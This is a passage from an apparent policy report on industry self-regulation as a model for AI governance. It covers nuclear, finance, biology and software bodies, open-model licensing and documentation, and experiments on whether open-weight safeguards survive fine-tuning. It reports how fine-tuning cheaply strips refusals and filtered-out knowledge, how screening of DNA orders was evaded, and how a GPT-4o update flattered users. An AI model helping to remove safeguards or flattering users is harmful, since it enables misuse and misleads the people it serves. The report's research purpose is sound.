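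Inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) visit each nuclear plant about every two years. A full review brings in 18 to 25 specialists, including staff from other plants, who watch operators handle simulated emergencies and examine everything from maintenance to fire protection. INPO gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5 and presents its findings to the utility's chief executive. Its standards often go beyond the law, and it gives weak plants more visits and help.

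If a company doesn't respond, INPO takes the matter to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. Ostrom found this kind of graduated penalty in lasting commons. INPO needed time to acquire this authority. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and a review by senior executives then strengthened its powers, according to a presentation published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

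INPO's leverage comes partly from insurance. Members let it send its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the utilities own together, and a plant's rating affects its premium. Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also requires reactor operators to help pay the damages from a serious accident at any operator's plant, so a careless utility puts its peers' money at risk as well as their reputation.

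The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, adds a more serious threat because it can shut a plant down. INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly, but if it finds a breach of federal rules, it must make sure the NRC hears about it. King and Lenox note that INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. In 1991 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections.

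American plants have become much more reliable since 1979, and the country has had no comparable accident. It is hard to measure how much of this is due to INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when almost every company in an industry joins a scheme at the same time, researchers have no outsiders to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Nuclear utilities also gain directly from careful operation. An INPO executive interviewed in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) said that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. By contrast, an AI developer that delays a release for more testing may just lose customers.

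New companies are now putting the model under strain. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, thought it too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer federal inspections. If those plans go ahead, INPO's success will have helped to weaken the regulator it relies on for much of its force.

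Other industries have admired INPO but found it hard to copy. Claims Journal (2010) reported that after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a co-chair of the presidential commission on the disaster suggested that oil companies might create a similar body, but he wanted it in addition to strong federal regulation.

AI developers share a reputation, as nuclear utilities did. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers what "an AI Three Mile Island" would do to the whole industry and proposes a specialised insurer for catastrophic harm, ideally owned jointly by the leading developers. The insurer could inspect developers and charge careless ones higher premiums. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, but he doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless the government makes developers buy cover.

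### Brokers: a private body with public powers

American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that the brokerage industry funds. FINRA can investigate its members, judge whether they broke its rules, fine them and expel them. A broker can't escape a fine by resigning and carrying on as before, because federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to belong. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calls membership "practically indispensable". FINRA therefore avoids the problem that made the club of five developers fail when the cost of testing rose to 5.

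FINRA avoids the problem only because the government oversees it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, must approve most FINRA rules and can overturn its penalties. Congress expanded the SEC's authority over such bodies in 1975, and the Cato Institute describes a long shift of power from the private regulators to the agency. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, calls the model "federally supervised". FINRA shows how an industry can pay for and staff much of its own regulation, but it is poor evidence of what a coalition can do without government direction.

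Industry money creates a conflict of interest, which FINRA addresses by requiring more public members than industry members on its board. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) warns that this may not be enough, because public members can acquire conflicts of their own. Congress heard similar worries in March 2026, when FINRA was rewriting its rulebook. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026) reported that critics called the project appeasement of the industry. Witnesses generally wanted FINRA to stay independent, but with closer SEC oversight.

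Some critics on the right would go further and abolish self-regulatory bodies such as FINRA. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites an earlier Examiner article that called for abolishing them because they are opaque and exercise powers that belong in government. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, raised constitutional doubts about copying FINRA, which has its own equivalent of judges. In 2024 such doubts led a federal appeals court to stop FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

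Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, accepts in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (2026) that a self-regulatory body could have a narrow role in AI, but argues that it can never regulate the industry on its own. He also fears a system that protects a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

The 2008 financial crisis gives his argument some support. From 2004 the SEC had supervised the largest investment banks under a programme they could leave at any time. After Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed, the agency's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme and concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work". Credit-rating agencies, paid by the companies whose debt they rated, also gave high ratings to mortgage investments that soon failed. The Council on Foreign Relations sees the same danger in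 AI developers paying for their own evaluations.

FINRA is the model for a proposed AI standards body, but its examiners have an easier task than AI evaluators would because they can compare a broker's records with detailed rules about money. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models, and that a test may reveal information the government wants to keep secret. Antitrust law is another obstacle for a body that Congress has not authorised. *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats it as the main legal limit on private rule-making.

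### Biology: a pause and a partial screen

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some feared that they might accidentally create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or spread cancer genes. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

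The following February, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger. They required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them for riskier experiments, and ruled out a few experiments entirely.

Asilomar is the best example of researchers stopping before any disaster forced them to. But the purely voluntary stage was short. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of US biological research, turned the recommendations into guidelines for everyone it funded. When Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, tried gene therapy on two patients in 1980 without the required approval, he lost research grants. The NIH relaxed its rules as evidence of safety built up. Companies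 that did not take NIH money could legally ignore the guidelines, though many promised to follow them.

The pause was also easier than an AI pause would be. The scientists belonged to a fairly small field, had few products at stake and expected to resume within months. A frontier developer would have to give up revenue while rivals caught up, and no single funder could cut off every developer. Asilomar's organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier but left out questions that mattered to the public.

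Deliberate misuse became harder to ignore once companies began making DNA to order. A customer sends a genetic sequence online and receives the DNA by post, so someone could in principle order pieces of a deadly virus. In 2009, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The consortium estimates that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

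That is impressive coverage for a voluntary group, but screening is only about as strong as its weakest provider, because a customer whom one company turns away can try another. Screening also costs money because skilled staff have to review suspicious orders, and their time makes up more of the price as DNA gets cheaper. A company that skips the checks can undercut its rivals. Very short pieces of DNA and desktop machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory create further gaps.

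Membership figures are also a poor measure of how well the checks work. In a test published in 2024, Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used simple disguises to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the order. The suppliers might reasonably have trusted the buyer, a genuine biosecurity organisation, but they should have questioned the disguised sequences.

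Cooperation worked better on the software that screens DNA orders. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening programs missed many of them. They had already worked privately with the programs' makers on a fix, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to still work. Everyone involved wanted better screening, and one good fix could serve many companies. Getting every DNA supplier to screen orders is harder. A 2024 federal policy would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, giving those suppliers a commercial advantage, but President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it in May 2025.

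### Software: paying for what everyone uses

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer and ask for it back. The server did not check the length, so it filled the gap with whatever was next in its memory, which could include passwords or encryption keys. The faulty code had been public for about two years when researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the flaw and disclosed it in April 2014.

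Anyone could have read the code during those two years, but few people had the time and skill to look for such mistakes. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Some of the richest companies in the world relied on it, but each had assumed that somebody else was maintaining it.

Within weeks the Linux Foundation set up a shared fund, the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. The money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code. In 2020 the Open Source Security Foundation took over the fund's wider mission.

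Secure code is close to a best-shot good, one whose quality depends on the largest single contribution, so it mattered little that most users gave nothing. The difficulty is knowing which programs to fund. In December 2021, for example, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, another widely used program that volunteers maintained. An AI coalition could raise money for shared tests or safety tools in the same way, but developers could still choose not to use them.

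### Comparing the cases

| Case | Few members | Visible failures | Outside inspection | Power to exclude | Regulator behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | No, 130 to 160 chemical companies | Yes, accidents and reported emissions | No | On paper | For pollution law, but not for the code |
| INPO | Yes, 22 | Yes, shutdowns and accidents | Yes, by INPO staff and peers | Yes | Yes, the NRC |
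| FINRA | No, thousands of firms | Partly, since fraud can stay hidden for years | Yes, by FINRA staff | Yes, subject to SEC review | Yes, the SEC |
| Asilomar | A fairly small field | No, the dangers were hypothetical | No | No, until NIH funding rules | From 1976, for funded research |
| Gene-synthesis screening | A few dozen companies | Rarely | Occasional tests by researchers | Yes, but outsiders can still sell | Mostly voluntary guidance |
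| OpenSSL funding | About a dozen donors | Only after someone finds a flaw | Yes, anyone can read the code | No | No |

INPO and FINRA, which exert the most control over their members, both combine inspection and exclusion with a strong regulator. Six cases are too few to separate the effects of these three features, so they don't show whether AI needs all of them. INPO also had few members and a shared insurer, which may also have contributed to its control. The cases are not a random sample either. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public already distrusted, so a simple comparison with industries that have no code would be misleading.

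The success of self-regulation is especially hard to judge when the disasters it is meant to prevent are rare. The nuclear industry might have gone decades without another meltdown even without INPO, and a gene-synthesis company with poor screening may never meet a customer who wants to cause an epidemic. By contrast, King and Lenox had thousands of measurements of chemical emissions. Even a perfect record of past self-regulation would come mostly from industries where people could tighten the rules after an accident, which might not be possible with some of the AI risks that these bodies hope to prevent.

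## Measured practice: release norms, licences and documentation in open-source AI

Open-source AI leaves a public record, although it has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory. Anyone can look up a model's licence, what its developer wrote about it and how often people have downloaded it. Researchers have used this record, mostly from Hugging Face, to count how many developers follow the community's own rules.

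### Staged release

One of the first release norms, staged release, came from a company, OpenAI. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt for several convincing paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version, about a twelfth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November. A staged release gives outsiders time to study a model and lets the developer stop if the early versions cause harm.

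The delay is useful only while nobody else publishes an equivalent, so a single release by another group can defeat it. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had reproduced the full model and would release it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and others, partly because he thought researchers should practise holding back before the stakes got higher. Two recent Brown University graduates disagreed, and in August they published their own version, built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that anyone with bad intentions could have done the same.

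When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The worst fears about the model were probably wrong, but finding that out took a delay of only nine months.

Leahy went on to co-found EleutherAI, which took a more open approach. It released models with 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021, 6 billion that June and 20 billion in February 2022. All were far smaller than GPT-3, which had 175 billion. EleutherAI's members argued that such models would spread anyway, and that safety researchers outside the big companies needed models whose internals they could examine.

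### A licence with forbidden uses

BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers that Hugging Face coordinated, looked for a compromise. In 2022 it published BLOOM, a language model about as large as GPT-3, and wanted to share the weights without giving up all say over their use. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) had already proposed writing ethical limits into licences so that courts could enforce them. BigScience (2022) did this in its Responsible AI License, or RAIL. Its main clauses work as follows:

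- Clause 2 lets anyone copy, modify and share the model free of charge, permanently.
- Clause 4 covers people who pass the model on or offer it as an online service. They must give recipients the licence and bind them to the same forbidden uses.
- Clause 5 forbids the uses listed in an attachment and tells users to make their own users comply.
- Clause 6 gives BigScience no rights over what the model writes, but makes the user accountable for it.
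- Clause 7 reserves BigScience's right to restrict a rule-breaker's use remotely, and tells users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version.
- Clauses 9 and 10 offer no warranty and limit BigScience's own liability.

The restrictions also follow the model into its descendants, including a new model that someone trains on BLOOM's output to imitate it.

The attachment lists 13 forbidden uses, including harassment, impersonation, harming minors, giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. The list does not name hacking or biological weapons, so only its general ban on breaking the law covers them. Another item forbids publishing the model's text without saying that a machine wrote it. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion page opened by BigScience member yjernite, one user objected that this rule would affect all research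 on linguistic steganography, the hiding of secret messages in ordinary-looking text.

It is unclear who could sue someone who breaks the licence's terms. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, examined a later, reusable version of the licence from a lawyer's point of view. Suppose BigScience releases a model, a company improves it, and a stranger uses the improved version to harass someone. The company could probably sue because it has an agreement with the stranger, and the copyright owner probably could too. Mitchell could not tell whether the victim could sue, or whether BigScience could act against the company if it did nothing about the violation. A stronger licence would require companies to enforce the terms and report suspected violations, and would let victims sue. Even then, many offenders would be hard to find or have too little money to be worth suing,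 though Mitchell thinks a credible legal threat can deter the rest.

The licence may also be hard to enforce through copyright. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that copyright requires a human author, and that courts have not settled whether model weights qualify. The terms could still bind people as a contract, but American courts are sceptical of contracts that a user never clearly accepted, such as terms shown only through a link.

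The open-source definition excludes these licences because it requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose. In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation, which has defended this principle since the 1980s, called RAIL licences unethical. According to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, the foundation complained that the licences do not require developers to share the training data and code that users need to control their own computing. It recommended copyleft licences, which require anyone who shares a modified version to keep it equally free. That would help users who fear the power of AI companies, but it would not stop a user from harming someone else.

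### What happens to the terms

RAIL licences, which forbid certain uses, spread quickly at first. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024), McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues found them on 1% of licensed Hugging Face models in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24% in January 2024. Image generators were the most common type of model with these licences, because many people modified Stable Diffusion, which came with one. Their 2025 follow-up, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, found that the share had fallen to 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models. The number of models with RAIL licences had still nearly doubled, to almost 80,000, but open-source licences without use limits had grown much faster and covered 61.5% of licensed models.

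Some leading developers have also moved away from binding restrictions. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* list prohibited uses for its open-weight Gemma models. But in *Gemma 4* (2026), Google announced that the new generation would carry the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence with no such list, and praised its "well-understood terms". Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models that Chae and colleagues examined in January 2026. Neither the models' documentation nor their licences mention the policy, so it probably binds nobody. Familiar terms attract users, so a developer has a competitive reason to drop restrictions even if it would like all developers to have them.

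Where developers do impose restrictions, other people often fail to pass them on. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for programs that used any of 9,112 popular models. They checked that each program loaded the model and did not just mention it in a comment. They judged that 35.5% of the 362,424 links they found between a model and a program broke the model's licence terms. In most of these cases, the model had an AI-specific licence, typically one that forbids certain uses, and the program had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of programs that used a model with an AI-specific licence kept a licence of that kind.

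These figures probably overstate how often people break the law, and they don't measure misuse. A programmer can choose a licence for their own code, and a program that downloads the model from Hugging Face when it starts may not count as redistributing it. When Jewitt and colleagues checked the links with a European Commission compatibility tool that lacks rules for AI-specific licences, it flagged only 3.2% of them. Still, someone who finds one of these programs on GitHub will rarely learn from its licence that some uses of the model are forbidden.

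Uploads of modified models provide clearer evidence, because the people uploading them are plainly redistributing the model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million Hugging Face models, found that when a modified version had a different licence from the original, the new licence tended to be more permissive. Uploaders who replaced the Gemma licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or the similarly permissive MIT licence.

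Much of this may be carelessness. Permissive licences require little more than that copies include the licence text and a copyright notice. Yet *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95.8% of 4,077 models with permissive labels lacked the text. In the same audit, 74.2% of GitHub programs had both the text and the notice. Programmers have had decades to make this a habit, and AI developers could presumably learn it too. In the earlier study, choosing a different licence would have resolved 86.4% of the conflicts between models and programs, so an automatic check at upload could fix many of them.

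Detecting forbidden uses is much harder. As McDuff and colleagues note, a code scanner can find a program that contains a model but can't detect whether someone uses it for harassment. In the five-developer example, a club had to catch about 83% of cheats before complying was the better choice. For a model that runs on a stranger's computer, the detection rate is likely close to zero.

### Model cards

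Model cards, which researchers at Google proposed in 2019, demand less than licences, since a developer only has to describe the model.

*What's documented in AI?* (2024) examines the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111, or 42.8%, had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and often left out limitations and evaluation. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads then rose somewhat. If good documentation attracts users, it is in developers' own interest to provide it.

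Chae and colleagues found model cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026, and 75.2% of the 500 had some safety-specific content. This measure is generous, because it relied partly on keywords and could count a vague warning that a model "may generate harmful content". The cards often did not explain how the developer had tested for harm or which other models had shaped the model's behaviour. Developers seem to gain little from writing more about safety, since the amount they wrote had almost no relationship with downloads. That amount depended mainly on the developer, with Meta and Google mentioning safety topics more often than Alibaba, which develops Qwen.

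In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) checked developers' documentation for five safeguards that matter particularly for open weights. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads among those that released a general-purpose model in 2025, and read the documentation for each one's most popular model family. The table shows the only two safeguards that any of the ten reported.

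| Model family | Developer | Filtering or selecting data for safety | Tests of whether tampering makes the model dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba, China | 1–3 sentences | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | None | None |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai, China | None | None |
| LLaDA-8B | Renmin University, China | None | None |
| EXAONE Deep | LG, South Korea | None | None |
| Gemma 3 | Google, US | 1–3 sentences | None |
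| gpt-oss | OpenAI, US | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron Nano | Nvidia, US | A paragraph | None |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft, US | A paragraph | None |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM, US | A section | None |

None of the ten mentioned training the model to resist tampering, methods for tracing its copies, or a staged release. OpenAI did not report a staged release for gpt-oss, six years after it had released GPT-2 in stages. It had, however, delayed an open-weight model for further safety tests, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes that delay as a possible precedent.

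The Chinese developers reported less than the American ones, but the gap mostly concerns data, and four Chinese families are a small sample. Casper and colleagues warn that a safeguard missing from the documentation may still exist, and they did not assess whether the reported safeguards worked. They also left out ordinary safety training and tests, which some of these developers describe. Neither their study nor Chae and colleagues' covers models released since January 2026.

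### What hosting platforms can do

A platform can require developers to fill in a safety section before it publishes their model. Hugging Face provides a template for model cards, but the sections on risks and limitations are optional. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would state which models a new one descends from, how its developer trained it to behave, and how it performed in safety tests. A platform could check that the card was complete, but it would need evaluators to verify the contents.

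Requiring people to fill out a request form slows access to a model, but one careless or dishonest recipient can leak it. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly.

The evidence on removal comes mainly from deepfakes, realistic synthetic images of identifiable people. For the Oxford Internet Institute study *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Civitai, a site for sharing image generators. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), the sample pictures beside each model made Civitai easier for casual users than Hugging Face. By December 2024 Civitai hosted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", and people had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Some of the subjects were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Making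 such a model took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer. Looking more closely at two popular families of image generators, Hawkins and colleagues found 2,083 deepfake models across Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% of which depicted women.

Civitai's rules banned sexual images of real people on the site, but not models that could produce them. Uploaders therefore chose innocent sample pictures and hinted at the models' real purpose in tags and descriptions. Hugging Face had a stricter rule against content that depicted people without their consent, but still hosted almost 200 of the deepfake models in the closer study.

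Civitai's strict ban on photorealistic depictions of minors did work. Hawkins and colleagues found no model on the site designed to produce them. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for making child sexual abuse material, and that it removed another five to ten models a month. Such material is also a serious crime in most countries, so the law is partly responsible for this result. The ban did not end the abuse, and Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images.

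In May 2025 Civitai banned all models designed to depict real people, citing new laws and pressure from its payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that by July users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. A separate archive site helped people find the copies. The ban may still have reduced the supply, because 5,000 is about a seventh of the number of such models on Civitai in December 2024. But the rest could be on other sites or in private collections that have not been counted.

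Hugging Face's enforcement has been uneven. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* found that the platform had removed models that imitated the Chinese president's voice but kept similar models of the American president. A study by AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found that Hugging Face hosted tools for making sexual deepfakes, as summarised in Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Transformer also investigated, and its article *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that some or all of the offending users' content was gone but most of their accounts seemed to remain. Banning prolific uploaders might achieve more than removing models one by one, since a single user had posted 975 of the celebrity models on Civitai.

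A platform that hosts most of the world's open models could enforce a common rule more easily than dozens of small platforms could. But it would also be a single point of failure, a danger illustrated by the 2026 breach of Hugging Face.

### Does openness make models safer?

Supporters of openness argue that if more people can examine a model, they will find more of its faults. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a near-frontier model. Openness also spreads control of a powerful technology beyond a few companies, which is a safety benefit for anyone who worries about how those companies or their governments might use it.

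The comparison with open-source software has limits. Programmers can read source code, but researchers only partly understand what a model's weights mean, and most open-weight developers withhold the training data. Making something public also doesn't ensure that anyone will inspect it closely. The Heartbleed bug was in OpenSSL's public code for two years before anyone reported it.

Acting on what inspectors find is also harder with open models. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's closed models, flattered users and could encourage self-harm, the company restored the previous version for everyone. It could not do the same for its open model gpt-oss, because people have their own copies. The maker of an open program cannot recall old copies either, but most users will install a security fix because the flaw endangers them. Someone who wants to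 make deepfakes has no reason to install a version that refuses, and can often remove a model's safeguards.

Openness is therefore most likely to improve safety when a fault harms the users themselves, as when a medical model gives wrong answers. The case is weaker when users want the dangerous behaviour and other people bear the harm. Even then, the added risk depends on what a malicious user could already do with a closed model, an older open one or a search engine. The added risk seems to have been small for GPT-2, but it was large for deepfakes because closed image generators usually have filters that block requests for them. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add overall.

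## Experiments: how far safeguards survive in open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor the model's use or withdraw it, as it could with a closed model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, warned in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing the weights of a dangerous model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

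The only safeguards that come with a model's weights are the ones the developer trained into it, and anyone with a copy can train it further. This further training, called fine-tuning, is normally used to adapt a model to a new job, but it can also remove safeguards. Developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, after it has learned the dangerous facts. Teaching it to refuse seems to leave that knowledge in place, so a little more training can make it accessible again.

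Researchers measure how long a safeguard lasts by counting the training steps it survives, each of which adjusts the model's weights slightly after a batch of examples. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the effects of the best methods for making a trained model forget something last only several hundred steps.

Some leading open-weight models have weak safeguards when released. The federal testing centre, then called CAISI, examined GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from Z.ai that was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. The model would help develop cyberattacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison.

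### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning dangerous facts during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model picks up most of its knowledge from a huge collection of text. The project brought together EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford. The researchers wanted to remove documents that might help someone make a biological weapon, then see whether fine-tuning could put the knowledge back.

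The main data set held about 410 million documents, too many for a large AI model to read cheaply. The researchers therefore built a filter with two stages:

1. A simple program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had drawn from research papers that experts considered sensitive. About 92% of the documents passed at once because they did not contain at least two of the terms.
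2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and decided which ones to remove.

In tests, the word search caught 98% of the sensitive documents, but about half of those it flagged were harmless. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and discarded everything the search flagged, which was 8–9% of all documents. The "weak" filter used the classifier only in the final part of training, where the classifier cut the share of discarded documents from 9.4% to 5.0%.

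The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Creating the two-stage filter and using it throughout training added less than 1% to the computing needed for one model. A $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining runs, which is a lot for a volunteer project but very little for a frontier developer.

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. The questions are easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. They also ran a harder version, in which the model had to judge each answer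 without seeing the others.

| Training data | Biothreat-proxy questions, multiple choice | Biothreat-proxy questions, harder version | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the harder version, but on the multiple-choice version they lost only 40–50% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Their general knowledge barely changed. The unfiltered model did not know much biology either, though, because the researchers stopped training once it could answer half of the original WMDP-Bio questions. A frontier model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remained.

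O'Brien and colleagues got their main result by fine-tuning the models on papers about the topics they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge either, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a leading safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. This robustness is useful because companies often fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents and could remove a safeguard by accident.

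Filtering did not help when someone gave the model the missing information. The filtered models did well in an "open-book" test, where the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the passage, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and the open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model. That is less reassuring when the model is an agent that can search thousands of papers and combine what it finds.

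How well filtering works also depends on what a developer is trying to prevent. In earlier studies, filtering out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in only a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Hacking may be difficult to filter because it relies on much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

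### Two challenges from 2026

The strongest follow-up, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers, several of them from AISI, trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

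The filter worked as intended at first. It made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their other abilities almost unchanged, and the effect grew with model size. Scaling the unfiltered models from the smallest size to the largest made them much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Models trained without viral proteins got 36% of that improvement, but 99% of the improvement on other proteins.

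Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance. Larger models cost more to restore, but even the largest needed only about $80 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the safeguard in the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost less than $100.

Both figures assume that the person has suitable data and knows how to use it. O'Brien and colleagues accepted that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" and expected data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP data sets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Filtering may therefore stop a casual user but not a well-funded group with its own biologists. Nobody has measured how good the data would need to be, so it is hard to say how many people fall between these two groups.

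The other challenge concerns the *Deep Ignorance* models themselves. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that in short fine-tuning runs the advantage of filtering could disappear or reverse, depending on technical choices unrelated to what the models knew. The runs lasted fewer than 300 steps, so they do not overturn the result for 10,000 steps, but they make it less certain that missing knowledge caused the slow relearning. Rosati and colleagues also proved mathematically that removing information from a model does not by itself guarantee slow relearning.

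Filtering training data still looks better than the alternatives. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), from November, ranks it among the most durable defences but tells developers not to rely on it alone. It also notes that researchers don't yet know which training documents produce which abilities.

This is a good problem for an open-source community to work on because other developers can copy the method without repeating the research, using the models and filtering code that EleutherAI and its partners released. But a filtered model protects the public only if people who want the missing knowledge can't download an equally capable unfiltered one, which makes filtering a weakest-link good. Four of the ten leading developers in Casper and colleagues' survey reported no safety filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that the frontier developers who mentioned filtering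 did not explain exactly what they removed or how they checked the result.

### Open safety classifiers

A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can rebuild some of the protections of a closed one. A common method is to add a safety classifier, a second model that checks messages against a set of rules. The classifier checks each request before it reaches the main model and each answer before it reaches the customer. The company can block flagged messages or send them to a human reviewer.

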